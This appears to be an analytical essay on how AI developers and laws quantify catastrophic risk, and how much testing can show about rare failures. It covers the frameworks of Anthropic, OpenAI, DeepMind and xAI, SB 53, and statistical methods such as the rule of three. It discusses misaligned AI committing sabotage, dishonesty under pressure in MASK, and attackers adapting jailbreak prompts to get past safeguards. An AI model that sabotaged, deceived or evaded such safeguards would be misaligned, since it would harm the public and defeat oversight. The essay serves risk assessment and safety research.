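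| California's SB 53 | One incident | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | One incident | None |
| EU code of practice | Each systemic risk from a model, including its reach | None, but developers must set their own criteria |

### From model thresholds to company-wide reports

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels that specified the safeguards a model needed once it had certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, even if that meant pausing until they were ready. The unit was the model, and whether it had crossed a threshold did not depend on how many people would use it.

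The 2023 policy did include a numerical safety margin. Anthropic was supposed to keep a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods), between its current models and the next threshold. It dropped the buffer in October 2024. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) explains that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently make predictions of that kind. It adds that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

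The number of people with access to a model still influenced the safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its security standard for models with dangerous biological knowledge did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them access, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The Next Web reported that the exchanges of the 50,000 contractors were unfiltered, which by the same reasoning was a more important gap than a handful of insiders.

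Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, replaced most of this system. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The old policy committed the company to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which GovAI notes are not hard commitments.

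The new policy's main tool for measuring risk is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly released models, plus internal models that could pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must assess the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

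This brings the policy close to a per-deployment limit, because a new model does not come with a new allowance. However, the policy sets no maximum, so it is not actually a limit. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, allows a report to describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, so the published total can be slightly out of date.

The policy's recommendations for the industry still use attackers as a unit. Under these recommendations, once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known biological or chemical weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic gives no figure for "significantly." If a model raised one team's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million, it would double the chance but add only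 a tiny risk from that team. With 10,000 such teams, the same change would add one expected catastrophe for every 100 attempts each team made.

For misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend), the policy instead recommends a strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. This recommendation does not involve an attacker, so the argument has to cover everything the systems do.

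### How Anthropic rates its total risk

Anthropic's most formal definition of risk, in the misalignment section of its August 2026 Risk Report, is the expected total catastrophic harm, after safeguards, from misaligned computations by the covered models. These are mainly Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable internal system that Anthropic does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

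A computation here is the processing a model performs in a particular context. It counts as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. A single answer may involve many computations, so the event being counted is smaller than a query. But the risk is a sum over all computations, so it measures the whole deployment.

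Nobody can examine every computation, so Anthropic groups them by type of misalignment. It distinguishes misalignment that it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across a broad range of inputs, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each type, the risk is

P × H × U,

where P is the chance that the misalignment exists, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic separately considers misalignment that somebody has engineered on purpose, and any routes to catastrophe missing from its list of eight. The report rates the parts in words.

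| Part of the estimate | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| Unknown, severe misalignment across many inputs | Very unlikely |
| Prevention of catastrophic harm if it exists | Somewhat likely |
| Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment in particular contexts | Low |
| Prevention of catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
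| Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | Low |

The formula requires multiplication, and words can't be multiplied. Suppose unknown misalignment across many inputs would cause a million deaths if nothing stopped it. If "very unlikely" means one in 1,000 and "somewhat likely" prevention leaves 30% of the harm, the expected toll is 300 deaths. If "very unlikely" means one in 100 and 45% of the harm remains, the expected toll is 4,500. Both readings fit the words, but the second gives a toll 15 times higher.

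Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low," up from "very low" in its previous report. Axios attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its arguments about naturally arising misalignment supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. He adds that the total could not have been "very low" anyway, because it includes the risk from engineered misalignment, which alone was "low."

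Raising the rating to account for uncertainty is correct if the rating is an expected value. Suppose Anthropic is 90% sure that the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10,000, but sees a 10% chance that its reasoning is wrong and the true figure is one in 100. The overall chance is then about 0.11%, 11 times the figure it considers most likely, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that its reasoning is wrong.

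Mowshowitz mainly objects that the definition is an accounting identity. The total must equal the sum of its parts, but he does not know how anyone would measure those parts. The breakdown is still useful because it shows which claims the overall rating depends on. For example, if Anthropic's models turned out to be good at hiding their reasoning, several of the ratings would fail together.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has also questioned one of the ratings. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the February 2026 report's claim that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development was very low. METR did not have to show that the risk was high, because a rating can be correct and still lack enough evidence.

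METR's staff had less access when they reviewed the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but made no redactions. The policy requires a full external review only when a report covers models that can automate AI research and leaves out information important for judging the risk.

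The August ratings may already be out of date. Anthropic activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy in November 2026, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish article relaying a Financial Times story.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has two policies that define severe harm differently. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's own approach, defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, severe harm includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic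 risk differently.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sorts models into tiers by what they would enable one attacker to do, regardless of how many attackers there are. A model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the third if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention. The second tier for hacking concerns substantial help to small organizations. OpenAI says the tiers quantify capabilities, and it sets test scores in advance that indicate when a model may have reached one.

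OpenAI then judges the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. It considers the probability and scale of harm, adds a safety margin, and does not deploy a model whose risk is above an acceptable level, which the framework does not specify. OpenAI must record why it considers a model's risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes could undermine that conclusion. A large increase in users could be one such change, so OpenAI could account for the size of a deployment without setting a limit per year.

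Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure. Version 3, from September 2025, defines critical capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. For biological and other weapons of mass destruction, a model reaches the first level if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Expected harm depends on how many such actors there are and how often they try, so this definition combines a per-attacker test with a total, but it does not specify a period or an amount. Before deploying a model that has reached a critical level, the company prepares a safety case, and an internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

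### xAI's answer rates

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 is a rare example of a numerical per-query commitment. For biology and chemistry, xAI compiled a set of harmless and restricted questions, and a model must answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted ones before deployment. For loss of control, a model must be dishonest in fewer than half of the test cases in MASK, a public benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it states when asked neutrally. A later revision may have changed these figures.

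xAI can check compliance before release, as with other per-query limits. Outsiders can repeat the MASK test but not the weapons test, because xAI keeps the weapons questions private.

But the permitted rates are high. A service that received 100,000 restricted queries a day could answer almost 5,000 of them and still comply, if real requests resembled the test. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 tries. If the model always answered the same 5% of questions, repeating a question would not help, but the consequences would depend on which questions it answered.

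Unlike the other policies, the framework includes a number, but that number applies to the rate at which restricted questions are answered. This rate is much further from the harm than what the other policies address, because an answer to one restricted question is not a weapon, and the framework does not convert the rate into a probability of harm.

### The single incident in law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight,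 carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft.

These numbers specify how large an event must be. The law does not specify what probability makes a risk "material", such as one chance in 100 or one in a million, or the period over which to calculate it. It requires large developers to publish a framework that includes their thresholds, and to follow it, so each company can choose its own unit for acceptable risk.

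New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced much of that bill with rules modeled on California's SB 53, including SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

The EU's AI Act takes a broader approach. It defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and by negative effects that can spread at scale, so harm to a great many people can count even if it comes from many separate events. Developers can sign the EU code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of systemic risks and to decide in advance what they will accept. Estimates can be numbers or words such as "moderate," so the code allows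 a numerical limit per deployment but doesn't require one.

### What happens to many small harms

The single-incident test excludes harm that is large only in total. If a chatbot's bad answers contributed to ten suicides a week, the yearly toll would be 520, more than ten times California's figure of 50. These deaths would not count as catastrophic, because each would be a separate incident.

It can also be unclear where one incident ends and the next begins. Suppose an AI agent, acting without meaningful human oversight, stole $2,000 from each of a million people. The $2 billion total would exceed California's $1 billion threshold if a court treated the whole operation as one incident, but not if it treated each theft as a separate incident.

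Anthropic's policy has an even higher bar. It uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and doesn't adopt the thresholds in any statute. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents and leaves lesser harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects. The company claims that known misalignment causes little expected harm. Mowshowitz accepts this only for catastrophes, because he thinks there is plenty of smaller harm. He also finds it odd that the August report leaves hacking out of its main threats. A model that made thousands of cyberattacks slightly more damaging could do more harm in total than one spectacular attack, although the usual justification for leaving hacking out is that individual attacks are not catastrophic enough.

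Lawmakers have good reasons to treat catastrophes separately from smaller harms. After a small harm, a victim or their family can often sue, and a large company can pay. No company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, so lawsuits are a weak deterrent. Society can also learn from the first few small harms and demand changes before there are many more. If a law used one threshold for both kinds of harm, the rare events it was meant to prevent might get too little attention.

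Other rules cover some of the smaller harms. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report how often they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. This gives an annual total for each operator, but it counts people in distress rather than failures. The EU code requires developers to report serious incidents involving their models, and a single death can qualify. These reports could help a regulator estimate total harm, but neither rule sets a maximum for it.

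### The dispute over numbers

Developers avoid numerical limits for reasons besides the difficulty of estimating risk. Anthropic writes in its policy history that tests fixed in advance may miss new dangers or be far stricter than the danger warrants. It also declines to guarantee that its protections against biological misuse will always meet its own recommendations, because attackers keep adapting. OpenAI similarly treats its measurements of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may later get better results from the same model.

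Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows that even a simple number can be hard to define. In February 2026, a model would have crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the progress itself. If a normal year multiplied effective compute by nine, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81. In July Anthropic revised the threshold again, so that it would not count as crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough that the overall pace stayed constant or fell.

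A developer can reasonably take this history as evidence that precise thresholds are fragile. Critics see another danger in it. Mowshowitz expects that when a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way around it. He accepts that companies should sometimes relax their rules when they have good evidence, but he wants a much higher bar for doing so, particularly when a model is about to cross a threshold.

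Verbal ratings leave even more room for adjustment. On its web page, Anthropic says its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models," but the main ratings are words. If the company defined "low" as, say, between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 a year, outsiders could compare its rating with other companies' ratings and check whether it used the word consistently across reports.

Even then, it would take many years to learn whether the rating was right. A company with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. If the yearly chance were 10%, it would still have a 35% chance of doing so, and a clean record would therefore only weakly favor the lower figure. A regulator that required a number would also have to define the harm and the unit. Otherwise, a company could comply by reporting a reassuring rate per query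 and never estimate its total risk.

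## How much testing can show at each scale

A developer that sets a numerical limit has to show that it meets the limit. The simplest evidence is a run of tests without a failure, and the number of tests needed depends on the limit and its unit. For a limit like xAI's, which allows the model to answer one in 20 restricted questions, 59 randomly chosen restricted questions without a failure would be enough. No company could run enough tests to show that the chance of any failure in a year of deployment is at most 1%.

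### The rule of three

Suppose that testers send n queries and see no failures. If the per-query failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the testers can rule out every value of p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot rule out solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. By this result, called the rule of three, n tests with no failures support a failure rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

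A thousand clean tests therefore support a rate below 0.3%. For the example service, with 365 billion queries a year, that allows more than a billion harmful answers annually. A billion clean tests support a rate below three in a billion, or fewer than 1,095 harmful answers a year.

The rule works for any unit of exposure. To show that the chance of a failure in one unit is at most 1%, testers need about 300 units without a failure, because 3/300 is 1%.

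| Unit | Clean units for a 1% limit | Amount of testing |
|---|---|---|
| One query | 300 queries | 300 queries |
| One user-year of 3,650 queries | 300 user-years | 1.1 million queries |
| One attacker's campaign of 200 hours | 300 campaigns | 60,000 hours |
| One year of deployment | 300 years | 110 trillion queries |

Some of these limits are much stricter than others, since a 1% failure rate per query would allow 3.65 billion failures a year. Verifying a per-query limit of one in a billion would take 3 billion tests without a failure, which a large company might manage. Verifying the attacker limit would take about 13 times as many hours as red teamers spent on Anthropic's prototype classifiers.

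The figure of 300 years does not depend on the size of the service. If the service handles N queries a year, keeping the chance of any failure in a year to 1% requires a failure rate of about 0.01/N per query. Setting 3/n equal to 0.01/N gives n = 300N, or 300 years of traffic. A company can run tests in parallel, but one whose computers can only just handle its traffic would need all of them for 300 years.

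Testers also have to recognize failures. If an automated judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a million, 110 trillion tests would produce 110 million false alarms for someone to check. If the judge also missed a fifth of real failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 3/n to 3.75/n.

### The same limit in aircraft software

Aviation engineers have faced the same problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. If the computer processes ten inputs a second, its failure rate per input has to be about one in 360 trillion. The same method divides a yearly limit among queries.

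Butler and Finelli found that testing could work for a system that receives few inputs and can process test inputs quickly. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the average wait falls to 1.3 years. Some uses of AI meet these conditions. For example, a tool that answers one query a day would need only about 110,000 clean tests to support a 1% yearly limit.

Testing can still take too long if programmers fix each failure and carry on. For one program, Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers removed bugs. The curve implied that they would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough, and that finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years. Common faults show up early, so the remaining ones are rare. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large systems in which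 about a third of the faults each caused errors only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate, the chance that software with a clean record of length t₀ will run for a further period t without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

One clean year gives only an even chance of a second, and a 99% chance of another clean year requires 99 clean years. That is fewer than the 300 required by the rule of three, because this calculation averages over the possible failure rates, while the rule of three sets an upper limit on the rate. The calculation also assumes that the observer starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, which Littlewood and Strigini concede is unrealistic.

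A company could count its real traffic as test evidence, but growth makes past traffic less informative. If traffic doubles every year, the service will handle about as much next year as in all previous years combined. The formula then gives an even chance of a failure next year, even if none has occurred so far.

### How far prior evidence can help

Before testing, a developer usually has evidence from how it built the system and how similar systems performed, and this can reduce the number of tests it needs. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence would help much with very strict limits. In one of their examples, software passes 1,000 hours of tests. An observer can then conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing only if they thought the odds were nearly even before the tests began.

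Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) got a more encouraging result for a less extreme limit in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a self-driving car needs 275 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe. But suppose that checks of the car's design have already made its engineers 90% confident that it is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues assumed the least favorable set of beliefs consistent with that confidence and found that 69 million miles would be enough.

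Engineers who start with 90% confidence need fewer clean miles to reach 95% than the rule of three requires, because the test only has to roughly double their odds, from 9:1 to 19:1. Engineers who start with 10% confidence have odds of 1:9, which the test has to multiply by 171 to reach 19:1. They need 476 million clean miles, more than the rule of three requires.

By the same calculation, for an AI service with a 1% yearly limit, a developer that was already 90% confident that the true risk was 100 times lower would need about 75 years of clean traffic instead of 300. A developer that was 10% confident would need almost 520 years.

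Strong prior confidence is hard to justify for a language model. Zhao and colleagues note that engineers cannot yet prove the machine-learning core of a self-driving car correct, so prior confidence rests on simpler backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. A chatbot's backups are mostly classifiers, which are machine-learning systems too. Developers also replace their models every few months and would need a separate argument that evidence about the old model applies to the new one.

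Later work has refined these methods. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives the worst-case chance that software will run without failure in future, which is closer to a per-deployment limit than a bound on the failure rate is. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that records that don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use them cautiously. A chatbot log that counts needless refusals and harmful answers together could mislead in the same way. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures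 can lead to seriously misplaced confidence.

Developers can also collect the evidence during a gradual release. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes expanding the use of a new system in steps, with safe operation so far supporting each expansion. For an observer with no prior view, a step that adds 1% to all past traffic carries about a 1% risk of a failure. Growing from a million queries to 365 billion in such steps would take almost 1,300 of them, and the chance of completing them all without a failure would be one in 365,000. Gradual release can keep the risk of each step low, but the public bears that risk while the developer gathers evidence.

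### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

The rule of three uses only the number of failures. A single query usually produces none whether its elicitation probability is one in 10,000 or one in a trillion, so the count rarely distinguishes the two. Jones and colleagues used more information from each test. They estimated the elicitation probability of each test query, looked at how fast the highest values rose as they added queries, and extended that trend to a much larger deployment.

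The most dangerous 1% of test queries indicate what to expect from the worst query in 100, and the most dangerous 0.1% from the worst in 1,000. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that −ln Q(n) shrinks as a power of n when n is large. Jones and colleagues therefore converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). They fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it, and extended the line.

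Suppose, for example, that the most dangerous 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. Going from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If the same pattern continued, two more tenfold increases would shrink it to −2.67 and then to −1.78. The worst query in 100,000 would then have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%, although the tester ran only 1,000 queries.

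Jones and colleagues use the extended line to forecast three measures of deployment risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability of any query. Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure.

To test the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to predict the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For aggregate risk, they simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by drawing some queries more than once. They compared their method, which uses only the ten most dangerous test queries, with a simpler one that fits a log-normal curve to all of them. The table gives average errors. Those for behavior frequency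 and aggregate risk are based on 1,000 test queries.

| Measure | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 orders of magnitude (50-fold) | 2.4 (250-fold) |
| Behavior frequency | 0.76 (6-fold) | 4.04 (11,000-fold) |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 (20-fold) | 2.5 (320-fold) |

The extreme-value method was clearly better, but its errors could be large. Its forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

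Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce a telltale keyword more than half the time.

Behavior frequency can support a per-query limit, and a per-deployment limit restricts aggregate risk. But the example service handles 500,000 queries in 43 seconds, so going from 1,000 test queries to a year of its traffic means extrapolating over 8.6 orders of magnitude. The experiments covered at most about three and a half. Jones and colleagues think the trend could extend to billions of queries, but Butler and Finelli saw little reason to expect a model that is accurate at moderate failure rates to stay accurate at extremely low ones.

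A forecast of high risk is still a good reason to delay a release, but a forecast of low risk is weaker evidence that the release is safe. The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and ten queries from a test cannot represent kinds of requests the test left out. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts during deployment, which would reduce how far they extrapolate and catch some changes in what people ask.

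### Estimating the risk of a single query

Forecasts of this kind require the elicitation probability of each test query, and estimating a tiny probability by repetition takes many samples. Angell and colleagues first measured how much a short test can miss. For each of 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, they compared one greedy answer with 10,000 sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
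|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe in the single test, but repeated sampling showed that Llama failed on more of the requests. Llama gave no harmful answers to 26% of the requests, but by the rule of three, each of these could still have up to a three in 10,000 chance of eliciting one.

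To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which estimates how often a rare event happens by making it more common and then correcting for the change. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, and sampled from this unsafe version. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in ten under the unsafe version. It will appear about ten times in 100 samples, and each appearance counts as 0.00001 of a failure. The average over all 100 samples is then about one in a million, which matches the original model.

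The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, for which ordinary sampling would usually find no failures. Pernice and Aranguri, researchers at MIT and the AI company Goodfire, reported a saving of up to 30 times on another small model, Qwen 3 4B. They blended it with an unsafe version in varying proportions, measured how often the blends gave harmful answers, and extended the trend to the original model. They warn that the trend may not hold in other settings. Even if a 30-fold saving carried over to a whole deployment, testing that would have taken 300 years would still take ten.

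Both methods estimate the risk of a particular prompt, as BEAVER does, but without BEAVER's certainty. Rewording the prompt can change that risk by orders of magnitude, so neither method by itself gives a failure rate for a whole service.

Angell and colleagues tried to forecast the risk of unseen queries. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, and used 30% of them to predict how likely the rest were to include a query above various levels of risk. The predictions were accurate, but they covered a group only a little over twice the size of the one used to make them, and both groups came from the same 309 requests. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so a regulator would need the developer's help to use it on a commercial model.

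### From repeated prompts to expected incidents

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses a simpler method, borrowed from the stress testing of electronics, to get deployment figures from test results. Testers run each prompt many times, estimate the failure rate, and multiply it by the expected number of queries to get an expected number of incidents.

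The study gave models 90 prompts covering 18 kinds of risk. With three answers per prompt, Google's Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 for safety and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 answers per prompt, the gap was much wider, and its size depended on what counted as a failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma, incidents per 100,000 queries | GPT-OSS, incidents per 100,000 queries | Ratio |
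|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Also answers that do not clearly refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Like the rates in system cards, these counts apply to queries similar to the test prompts, not to ordinary traffic. If the example service received 100,000 such queries a day, it would give 1,262 harmful answers with GPT-OSS and 5,361 with Gemma, but the test cannot show how many of these queries the service would receive.

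Repeating prompts also cannot make up for testing too few. Suppose that 0.5% of risky prompts always produce a harmful answer and the rest never do. A random set of 90 prompts has a 64% chance of including none of the prompts that produce harmful answers, however often the testers repeat each one. If the testers treated 9,000 clean answers to those 90 prompts as independent tests, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one in 3,000, although the true rate is one in 200. Counting each prompt as one test instead gives a bound of about one in 30.

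Such tests are cheap enough to run after every change to a model. Broadwater put the cost of generating and judging 50 answers to each of 225 prompts at about $0.95 per model. At that price, the 110 trillion tests needed for the yearly limit would cost more than $9 billion, even for small models like these. Repeated prompts can therefore support per-query comparisons and rough estimates of expected incidents, but not a claim that failures will almost never happen.

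### Attackers who adapt

All these methods assume that the tested queries represent the ones the model will receive. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing each query based on earlier replies. In their misuse tests, Jones and colleagues used queries from a model that did not respond to the target's answers, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt.

An attacker who adapts can make a forecast wrong by many orders of magnitude. Suppose one wording in 100 million gets past the safeguards. Someone who tries wordings at random needs about 69 million attempts for an even chance of finding one. If every ten attempts let an attacker narrow the search to the most promising tenth of the remaining wordings, 80 attempts would be enough. A forecast based on random wordings would not predict this attacker's success, even if it were correct for people who try wordings at random.

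Testers can search for dangerous queries in the same way, but Jones and colleagues point out that such searches may find failures too rare to matter in real use, or miss failures that a different kind of search would find.

A per-attacker limit therefore needs tests that count each whole campaign as one trial. Even then, a test with no successes so far can mislead if attackers are still learning. In Anthropic's public test of its classifiers, all four people who succeeded did so in the last two of seven days. If all 339 participants had taken part in the first five days, the rule of three would have put the share who could succeed below 0.9%, but by the end 1.2% had succeeded.

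Automated attackers could make it practical to run enough campaigns. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying their method to an entire red-teaming program, to estimate the probability that it finds any harmful answer, even over several messages. The program could then adapt during a campaign. But if one program ran 300 campaigns and found no harmful answers, that would support a 1% limit only for attackers who search the way that program does.

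## Whether failures are independent of one another

Multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries gives the expected number of failures even if the failures are related, but the chance of at least one failure, or of a disastrous number in one day, also depends on how they cluster. If each of n queries fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure ranges from p, when all the queries fail together or not at all, to np (capped at 100%), when failures overlap as little as possible. With an average of one failure per million queries and a billion queries a day, the chance of at least one failure in a day could be anywhere from one in a million to 100%.

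### Three systems with the same average

Imagine three services that each receive a billion queries a day and average one failure per million.

- In the even-chance system, every query has the same independent one-in-a-million chance of failing.
- In the bad-prompt system, one prompt in a million always fails and the rest never do.
- In the hidden-flaw system, there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that makes one query in 10,000 fail. Otherwise it never fails.

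The table assumes that ordinary users send ten queries a day and rarely repeat a prompt.

| | Even-chance | Bad-prompt | Hidden-flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a day | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures on most days | 940 to 1,060 | 940 to 1,060, until a bad prompt spreads | 0, or about 100,000 with the flaw |
| Chance of any failure in a year | practically 100% | practically 100% | 1% |
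| Chance that a given user encounters one in a year | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.31% |
| Average attempts for ten harmful answers | 10 million | about 1 million | 100,000 with the flaw, otherwise impossible |

Ordinary users face almost the same risk in all three systems, as long as they vary their prompts. Someone who repeated the same 100 prompts all year in the bad-prompt system would have only a one-in-10,000 chance of using a bad one, but if they did, they would encounter about 36 failures.

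The two systems differ more when users are attackers. In the even-chance system, one success doesn't make the next more likely. In the bad-prompt system, an attacker who finds a bad prompt can reuse and share it. If 10,000 people each sent it once a day, the service would have 11,000 failures a day instead of 1,000, and its failure rate per query would be 11 times as high. A rate that testers measured before the prompt spread would no longer apply.

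For the deployment as a whole, how the three systems rank depends on the type of limit. They rank equally under a cap on expected failures. Only the hidden-flaw system meets a requirement that the chance of any failure in a year be at most 1%. But if society could cope with 1,000 failures a day and not with 100,000, the hidden-flaw system would be the most dangerous.

The hidden flaw is also the easiest problem to test for. If it shows up in testing at the same rate as in use, 30,000 queries without a failure reduce the chance that the model has it from 1% to about 0.05%. The same number of queries has only a 3% chance of revealing a failure in each of the other two systems.

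### Repeated failures within one model

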